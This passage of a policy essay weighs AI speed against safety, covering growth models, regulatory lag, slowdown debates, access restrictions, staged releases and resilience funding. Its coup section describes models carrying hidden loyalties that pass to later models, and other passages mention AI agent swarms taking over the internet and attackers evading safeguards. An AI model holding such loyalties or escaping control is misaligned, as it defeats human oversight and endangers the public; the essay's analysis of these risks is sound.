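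In their illustration, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. By the same formula, cutting the hazard by a tenth in every future year would raise it by about 2.9 points. So even in a model that favours speed, a modest improvement in safety can raise the chance of survival about four times as much as a ten-year leap.

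### When speed makes things worse

The fuller model also assumes that society sets safety policy well, spending on safety until another dollar would do as much good if spent on consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't assume that policymakers care much about the distant future, but they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result.

In one example, protection improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. The hazard in year t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and grows as (1 + t)^k. If k is below 1, the cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.5 that is 2, so the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. With k = 0.9 it is 10, and the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. At k = 1 or above, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The example is very close to the worry of people who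 want to slow AI, that laws and institutions improve at a different pace from the machines.

Rivalry is one reason a rich society might choose badly. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of an early draft, objected that countries buy dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however much they consume. The Cold War supports this objection, since the superpowers built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads while growing richer. Companies may face similar pressure. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings such AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the circumstances of the race.

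Another objection is that the danger may come more from developing new technologies than from having them. In Bostrom's urn, for example, the danger lies in drawing a ball. In a second version of their formula, Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore let the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years needed to reach a given level of technology, so without any safety policy the total hazard stays the same. If ζ is 2, the yearly hazard quadruples and the total doubles.

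For AI, ζ could easily be above 1. A company that releases a new model every three months instead of every six has less time to learn from one before it trains the next, so each release may be more dangerous than at the slower pace.

Good safety policy strengthens the case for faster progress in this version too. Once society has begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total danger if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 when β = 2 and γ = 1.5. But this high limit depends on one safety measure covering many experiments, as testing sewage for viruses does. If every laboratory needs its own safety equipment and inspectors, faster progress requires more of both.

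A newer version of the paper is slightly more cautious. In a passage reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept that there can be a speed beyond which faster growth adds to the danger. In the paper's abstract, they still conclude that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and "may easily be high".

### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones studies a different choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI could make consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but with a small chance each year of killing everyone. How long should people use it? Jones finds that they should continue until

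value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

An American's year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so the left side is now about 6. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the right side is 10. As people get richer they value a year of life more highly relative to their consumption, and they should stop when the left side reaches 10. How rich they are by then depends on γ:

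| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the right side is 5, which is already below 6, so people should stop at once in all three cases. With γ = 1, then, people should use AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, but not at all if it is 2 per cent. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures, and nobody can currently measure the difference between them.

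Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking. With γ = 2, it is 4.9 per cent if AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year. Even infinite consumption, starting immediately, would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent, because the well-being people get from consumption has an upper limit when γ is above 1. If fast growth also came with medicine that halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 29 per cent, because longer lives can make up for a risk of death in a way that extra consumption can't.

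In these figures, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many would reject that, since only the first could end human history. Jones also mentions the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, but leaves it out of the figures.

A high γ therefore supports caution in Jones's model and speed in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. The main difference is that Jones's society faces no risk of extinction without AI, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's already has dangerous technology that it needs to outgrow. It is fair to criticise Jones for leaving out existing danger, but how much this matters depends on how large that danger is. If the world faces a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year without AI and AI adds another 1 per cent a year, each year of using AI would have to remove as much danger as ten years without it contain just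 to break even.

### Laws that arrive after the models

Neither model describes how a government puts a safety measure in place. Officials have to notice a problem, consult the people affected, pass a rule, hire and train inspectors, and wait while companies buy equipment. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He points out that AI now writes most of the leading AI companies' code, although four years earlier it could hardly produce one sensible line.

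The American policy on screening DNA orders, for example, will take about eleven months from its announcement in November 2026 to come into full effect. AI models took less time than that to get from first completing The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated break-in, to solving the much harder Zero Energy. Eleven months is also quick for a regulation. A new law might easily take three years. If the length of hacking task that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as the institute estimated in February, it would grow about 200-fold in that time. Such trends may not last that long, but a law written for the models available when drafting began could be badly out of date by the time it took effect.

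Some of the delay is useful. A consultation gives a small hospital time to explain that it can't afford to comply with a proposed security rule, and a court case lets someone challenge an official's mistake. A government that used AI to write laws in an afternoon would still need people to obey them, and people who have had no say may refuse. Emergency powers are faster, but like Bostrom's surveillance system, they are dangerous if the wrong people hold them.

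### Does AI speed up judgement too?

Society could keep pace more easily if AI also helped people understand problems and agree on what to do. Forecasting is the simplest test of this help, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, runs a seasonal tournament called the Metaculus Cup. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 cup, and an AI system reportedly won one of the 2026 cups.

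Beating experienced forecasters in a forecasting cup would be an achievement, but a cup covers only a few dozen questions that resolve within months. A government deciding how to regulate AI needs forecasts of events that may be years away or have never happened, and it has to believe those forecasts and act on them. Better forecasts would still help officials start earlier, because human experts can badly misjudge the pace of AI, as the AI Security Institute did with Zero Energy.

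AI can also help people find positions they share. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system for this in *Science*. Members of a small group wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose the one with the best overall ranking. The members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it. People preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

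A system like this could collect the views of thousands of people much faster than public meetings can. However, the system did not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that was wrong. The participants also had nothing to lose by compromising, unlike a company that expects a new rule to cost it billions.

AI has become very good at changing people's minds. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had out-persuaded debate champions. Persuasion can improve people's beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But AI can also persuade people of false claims. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended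 to make them less accurate.

Even an honest persuader can make a society's decisions worse by making everyone think alike. Suppose 101 people vote and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, because mistakes tend to cancel out. If an AI system that is right 70 per cent of the time persuades all of them, each voter becomes more reliable, but the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. Real voters are never fully independent, so the loss would be smaller.

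In all three cases, AI is better at producing forecasts, drafts and arguments than at getting people to act on them. Analysts who advise a minister may soon work much faster, but the minister will still need a majority in parliament.

### Who wants to slow down, and who doesn't

If institutions can't speed up enough, another option is to slow AI down. Amodei called for this on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He also asked democratic governments to coordinate their safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China, since one company acting alone would not be enough.

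Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed support, though NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) notes they don't agree on how to do it.

President Trump rejected the idea, calling the fears "a hoax" and arguing that the United States leads China in AI and must keep its lead. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of regulatory capture, which means using rules to protect a company from its competitors. Sacks added that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission, and has a selfish reason to do so, because it could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, also thinks people exaggerate the risks.

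Sacks is right that companies don't need permission to be careful. But a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and someone else may release an equally dangerous model a few months later. His suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable too, though Amodei could gain from a slowdown and still be right about the danger.

Smaller companies share that suspicion. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute in the United Arab Emirates whose model is about six months behind the leaders, told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, particularly objected to companies privately arranging a slowdown. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow development. A government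 rule that applied to everyone would address the complaint about private deals better than a voluntary pact would.

The worries about small companies and China apply to different kinds of slowdown. A freeze on everyone preserves the leaders' advantage, which hurts smaller companies such as Cohere but stops China from overtaking, whereas a freeze on only the leading American companies lets both their smaller rivals and Chinese companies catch up. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, wants a freeze negotiated with China that lasts until both governments can ensure that AI will not escape human control. This would address the worry about China if each country could check the other's compliance, but it would not help Cohere catch up.

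In September, The Straits Times described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought major safety laws unlikely before a serious incident. The administration opposes slowing AI, but in November it tightened the rules on DNA orders, restricting one of the materials that an attacker would need.

### What a delay could buy

The value of a slowdown depends on what people do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, November 2026) examines proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI. One is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Another would cap each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors, at, for example, 1 per cent per month. Even at that cap, a company at the limit for a year would have an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With five such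 companies, the chance that at least one would do so is 45 per cent, if their risks are independent.

Gan separates the danger of running existing models from the danger of moving to stronger ones. A pause in development removes only the second danger, and only while the pause lasts. If nobody does safety research during the pause, existing models will stay as dangerous as before, and the next ones will be no safer when development restarts.

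Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, it then takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A delay of up to 12 months is acceptable, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole job about 17, which fits within the 30 months available. But if safety research were only a little over half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take up all 30 months and leave no computing power for developing the model.

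Delaying research to work on safety sets a company back less than it seems, because computing power keeps growing. In the scenario it quadruples every year, so a company that spends its first year on safety can then repeat its original research plan with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for customers and more safety research. Gan finds that even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, while customers lose about 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. With the productivity he assumes, the plan with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start, and they lose about 4 per cent.

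These figures, including the 75 per cent, are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Amodei thinks today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is wrong, a one-year pause might achieve very little. A regulator that doesn't know how productive the research is has to plan for the least productive case it can't rule out, so better evidence could shorten the delay as well as reduce the danger.

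## Who should have access, and can defence be put first?

Slowing AI down for everybody is one way to give defenders more time. A company can also let defenders use a new model before anyone else, or keep its most dangerous abilities from the public. Restricting access means fewer people can use the most powerful AI to break into a hospital's computers or try to make a pathogen. But if only a few people can use it, they gain power over everyone else, who will have nothing as good to stop them with.

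### A coup that needs fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, examine the danger of narrow access in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing a country has always needed other people's help. A general needs soldiers, and a president who ignores the courts needs officials willing to ignore them too. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to reverse Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials without refusing orders.

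Suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.7 per cent. If AI replaces all but five of them, that chance rises to 95 per cent. The true figures would differ because real plotters choose their allies carefully, but replacing people with AI would still remove people who might stop the plot.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could install AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law. An engineer could hide a loyalty in a model, which could then pass it on to later models it helped train. Or a small group inside a company or government could keep to itself an AI system far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons. Their proposed remedies include having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties and giving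 several independent institutions access to the strongest systems.

This danger lies mostly in the future. Today's AI can't arrest a judge or guard a television station, so plotters would still need people to do these things. The danger will grow if armies and police forces replace many of their staff with machines.

Preventing a monopoly doesn't require giving everyone access. Suppose a company shared its strongest model with 1,000 organisations, including courts, universities, newspapers and rival companies, and each had 100 users. If one in a million users attempted a catastrophe each year and one attempt in 100 succeeded, the yearly risk of a catastrophe would be about 0.1 per cent with these 100,000 users, compared with 9.5 per cent with ten million. But whoever chose the organisations could leave out their own critics.

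### Preparing for powerful AI or keeping it scarce

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would rather prepare society for powerful AI than try to restrict access to it. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call such restrictions "nonproliferation", after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They consider nonproliferation brittle, because one leaked model could defeat it. They also think it would leave more services running on the same few models, with the same flaws, and allow only a few companies' researchers to study the strongest systems closely.

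The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares restricting AI with controlling nuclear weapons. Nuclear control took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was feasible partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. The paper argues that AI has no such bottleneck, so a government that wanted to keep it scarce would have to restrict more and more, from publishing models to perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. If these restrictions gained only a few months, the paper would rather see the effort go into defences that work wherever an attack comes from.

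Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent the automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders paid for much of their development and could use them better because they had deeper access to their own systems. The internet's early years are less reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that computer worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again.

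In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose spreading dual-use technologies that favour defence and withholding those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. A web browser that updates often can benefit from widely available tools for finding flaws. But a waterworks may be unable to install fixes because it can't interrupt its service, or because the company that wrote its software has gone out of business. An attack on a power grid could destroy transformers that take years to replace.

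Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips, companies to protect their models from theft, and both to work to prevent misuse, so that terrorists can't get dangerous AI. They think chips play the role for AI that uranium played for nuclear weapons. They also oppose a single government project to build superintelligence. Rivals could see its data centre from space and would probably sabotage it, and they want the threat of sabotage to deter any state from seeking a monopoly. This deterrence might help keep power divided between states, but it would do much less to protect citizens from their own government.

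Recent experience supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about scarcity. SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin (2025) points out in *d/acc* that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a model about as good as the best for a reported $6 million. Chip controls can still limit how many AI agents someone runs at once. This would matter against a state that wanted millions of agents, but the PaperCut attacker needed only hundreds.

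Hendrycks and colleagues' rule is also easier to apply to single abilities than to whole models. The same model might help a browser company defend itself, help a criminal attack a waterworks, and help someone else alter a virus. A company that runs the model on its own computers can refuse the request about the virus and answer the others. If the company publishes the model's weights, the parameters that determine how it behaves, users can retrain it to answer all three.

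Publishing a model's weights has benefits. Bengio and colleagues note that a hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and that researchers can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. But nobody can recall a published model or make everyone install a safer version. Checking only whether each new model is much more dangerous than those already available would also miss small increases in risk that compound. If each release raised the risk by 5 per cent, 20 releases would raise it by about 165 per cent.

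### Can defence do without a central authority?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to build technologies that favour defence without giving central authorities more power. He calls this d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He thinks the two aims support each other, because when defence is easy, smaller communities can look after themselves instead of needing a strong protector, who may then rule them permanently. He also thinks central authorities can be a source of danger, and gives as an example the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that COVID-19 spreads through the air.

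Buterin illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already have good air filters, pocket devices detect the new virus in the air, and anyone with ordinary hospital equipment can follow published instructions for making a vaccine. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their device sounds an alarm and stay at home when they test positive. Together, these measures are enough to end the outbreak. If each case would otherwise infect three people, filters that halved this to 1.5 and precautions that prevented 40 per cent of the remaining infections would bring the number down to 0.9.

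Buterin was most persuaded by the criticism that there might not be time to build these defences. If AI could match people within three years and far surpass them three years later, society would have to slow the dangerous technologies as well as speed up the protective ones. In response, he proposed making the people who build and use AI legally liable for the damage it does. He would also consider holding the owners of any equipment it hacks liable, to give them a reason to secure it. But a poor hospital could then owe damages for an attack it couldn't afford to prevent.

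If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every device worldwide or none, so the bodies could not use it to favour one country or company. But any one body could stop nearly all industrial AI by refusing to sign. This is a large exception for a philosophy that distrusts central power, though it is probably safer than letting a single government decide.

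Buterin also thinks that a military is the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and that governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. A pause that exempted them would not cover the source he worries about most.

### Sorting technologies in advance

Buterin's proposal is a version of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, compare it to developing low-emission energy sooner to limit climate change. They credited the idea to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* when they announced the paper in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*. A society can delay a dangerous technology, or it can bring forward a safety technology such as a better lock on a laboratory door, a defensive technology such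 as a vaccine, or a substitute such as a harmless virus that scientists could study instead of a deadly one.

If a new way of attacking power stations were due to appear in 2030 and the defence against it in 2033, speeding up the defence by two years and delaying the attack by one would remove the three-year gap.

This approach requires someone to predict what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Prediction is harder, because the people who develop a dual-use technology often can't tell which use will matter more. In the 1990s the American government thought strong encryption was dangerous because it would help criminals hide their messages, so it restricted exports and investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed most of the restrictions,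 and encryption became the basis of secure online banking. An official who had sorted technologies by their apparent danger in 1993 might have delayed one of the most useful defences of the next 30 years.

Bengio and colleagues warn that research meant to make society more resilient can also help attackers. For example, a system that helps a government understand public needs could also help it monitor its opponents. They cite a study suggesting that biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

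It may be easier to judge which individual steps favour defenders than which whole technologies do. Finding a flaw helps whoever knows about it, and even publishing a repair can help attackers, as the PaperCut campaign showed. Installing the repair helps almost only the defender. Replacing the vulnerable code is better still. TRACTOR, a programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency, aims to translate old software from C, a programming language that allows many common memory errors, into Rust, which prevents most of them. Attackers gain little from this work because it removes a whole class of flaws instead of revealing them one by one.

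*Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the more ambitious possibility of technologies that work only when used for defence. For example, a company could let its model search only programs that the customer had proved they owned. This would probably work quite well for private software if the company hosts the model. It would do little for open-source software, which anyone may inspect, or for an open-weight model, whose users could remove the check.

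### What can defenders do in four months?

A staged release gives a new model to progressively larger groups, often starting with testers and defenders. Supporters accept that attackers will eventually get something similar, but they want hospitals and software companies to use the model first to find and fix their security weaknesses. How long defenders have depends on how soon someone else releases an equally capable model, especially one that anyone can download and alter.

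Epoch AI puts open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. The AI Security Institute has estimated that two leading open models are four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. Suppose defenders spend the first month finding a flaw and writing the repair. A four-month lead then leaves three months to install it, and a seven-month lead leaves six. Other defences take longer:

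| Defence | Usual time | Ready within 4 months? | Ready within 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to a self-updating browser | Days after the repair is ready | Nearly everywhere | Nearly everywhere |
| Repair to a firewall or similar equipment | Median of 32 days, but only 54% fully repaired | About half at most | About half at most |
| Repair to a machine that stops once a year | Up to 12 months | About 25% | About 50% |
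| New American rules on DNA screening | About 11 months | No | No |
| Vaccine against a new virus, at COVID-19 speed | About 11 months | No | No |

The firewall figures come from Verizon's 2025 study, which covers a limited set of known flaws. The row for machines assumes that their yearly shutdowns are spread evenly across the year. The table shows that three extra months could help power stations and water companies a good deal. The extra time would do little for organisations that never install repairs, because they need money or staff more.

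If defenders always get new models four months before the public does, a browser company that repairs flaws within a month will usually stay ahead of attackers. A waterworks that needs 12 months will be open to attack for about eight months after criminals can find the same flaw, and by then newer models may have found others.

One company has little control over how long the delay lasts. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies in April 2026, and within a few months OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which matched it on a range of hacking tests. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and OpenAI could watch for misuse, so launching it was less dangerous than publishing the weights. But defenders had exclusive access to a model this capable for much less time than the gap between closed and open-weight models would suggest.

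It made sense to give access to large software companies first, because they can protect many customers at once by repairing a program they all use. But the customers still have to install the repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan call Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, important but insufficient, and want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. The PaperCut attack came less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. More secrecy about Mythos would not have stopped it, because the attack used a cheaper model against flaws that already had a repair.

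OpenAI restricted the most dangerous abilities of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. It began releasing Astra in September 2026 in a form that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Ordinary users could therefore use the model's other abilities without waiting. However, according to Bengio and colleagues, attackers still get around safeguards at a high rate. Refusals can also hinder defenders, because a technician at a small clinic who asks how an attack works may look much like an attacker.

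Secrecy is even harder to maintain against a government's hackers. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers, although as of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. Securing the buildings and the hardware supply chain would probably take years, much longer than the head start would last.

In biology, a head start of a few months is far too short to prepare for most attacks. Nobody can finish a vaccine against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, and filling a national stockpile of respirators may take years. Restrictions may still be more useful here than in computer security, because no repair could make everyone immune within a month. Companies can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data, which could let them publish a model that is good at programming but poor at helping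 to make viruses. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite, removing this material was ten times as effective as later safeguards at preventing people from retraining a model for harm, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

Companies could release a model with a dangerous ability when defences are ready instead of after a fixed number of months. If the model could help hackers, they might wait until a given share of hospitals had installed the most urgent security updates. But a rival could release a similar model before then, and if too few hospitals installed the updates, the wait might never end. A deadline would give hospitals more reason to hurry, and governments could help those that were going to miss it.

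### Paying for resilience

Access controls provide only limited time, so the results depend heavily on what people build in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues group resilience measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, keep working during it, recover afterwards or adapt before the next one. For a cyberattack on a hospital, the measures could be regular checks for flaws, a way to cut off infected computers, offline backups, and a duty to report what happened so that other hospitals can learn from it.

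Companies and governments have begun to pay for such work, though often not for the hospital's most urgent needs. By February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for subjects such as labelling AI-generated media. OpenAI had committed another $50 million to AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity, and Anthropic had announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects. The AI Security Institute was awarding up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems.

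Together these come to less than $70 million, about 0.2 per cent of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has made a larger commitment, pledging $25 billion to a group of causes that includes AI resilience, and Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab could receive up to £300 million. Buterin's ideas have also attracted support. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First created a programme for companies that build defensive technology.

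Resilience is underfunded because whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Governments can change this by buying respirators in advance, offering tax credits for backup equipment, or making companies liable for failures they could have prevented. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that politicians find it easier to restrict a few AI companies than to coordinate thousands of hospitals, utilities and local councils. They prefer coordination but admit that the American government has done it badly so far.

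There is little evidence about which measures work best against AI-related dangers, so governments should test them before buying them everywhere. They could ask some hospitals to run for a day without their main computers, or see how quickly a region can distribute masks. These exercises should include the services that hospitals depend on. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work.
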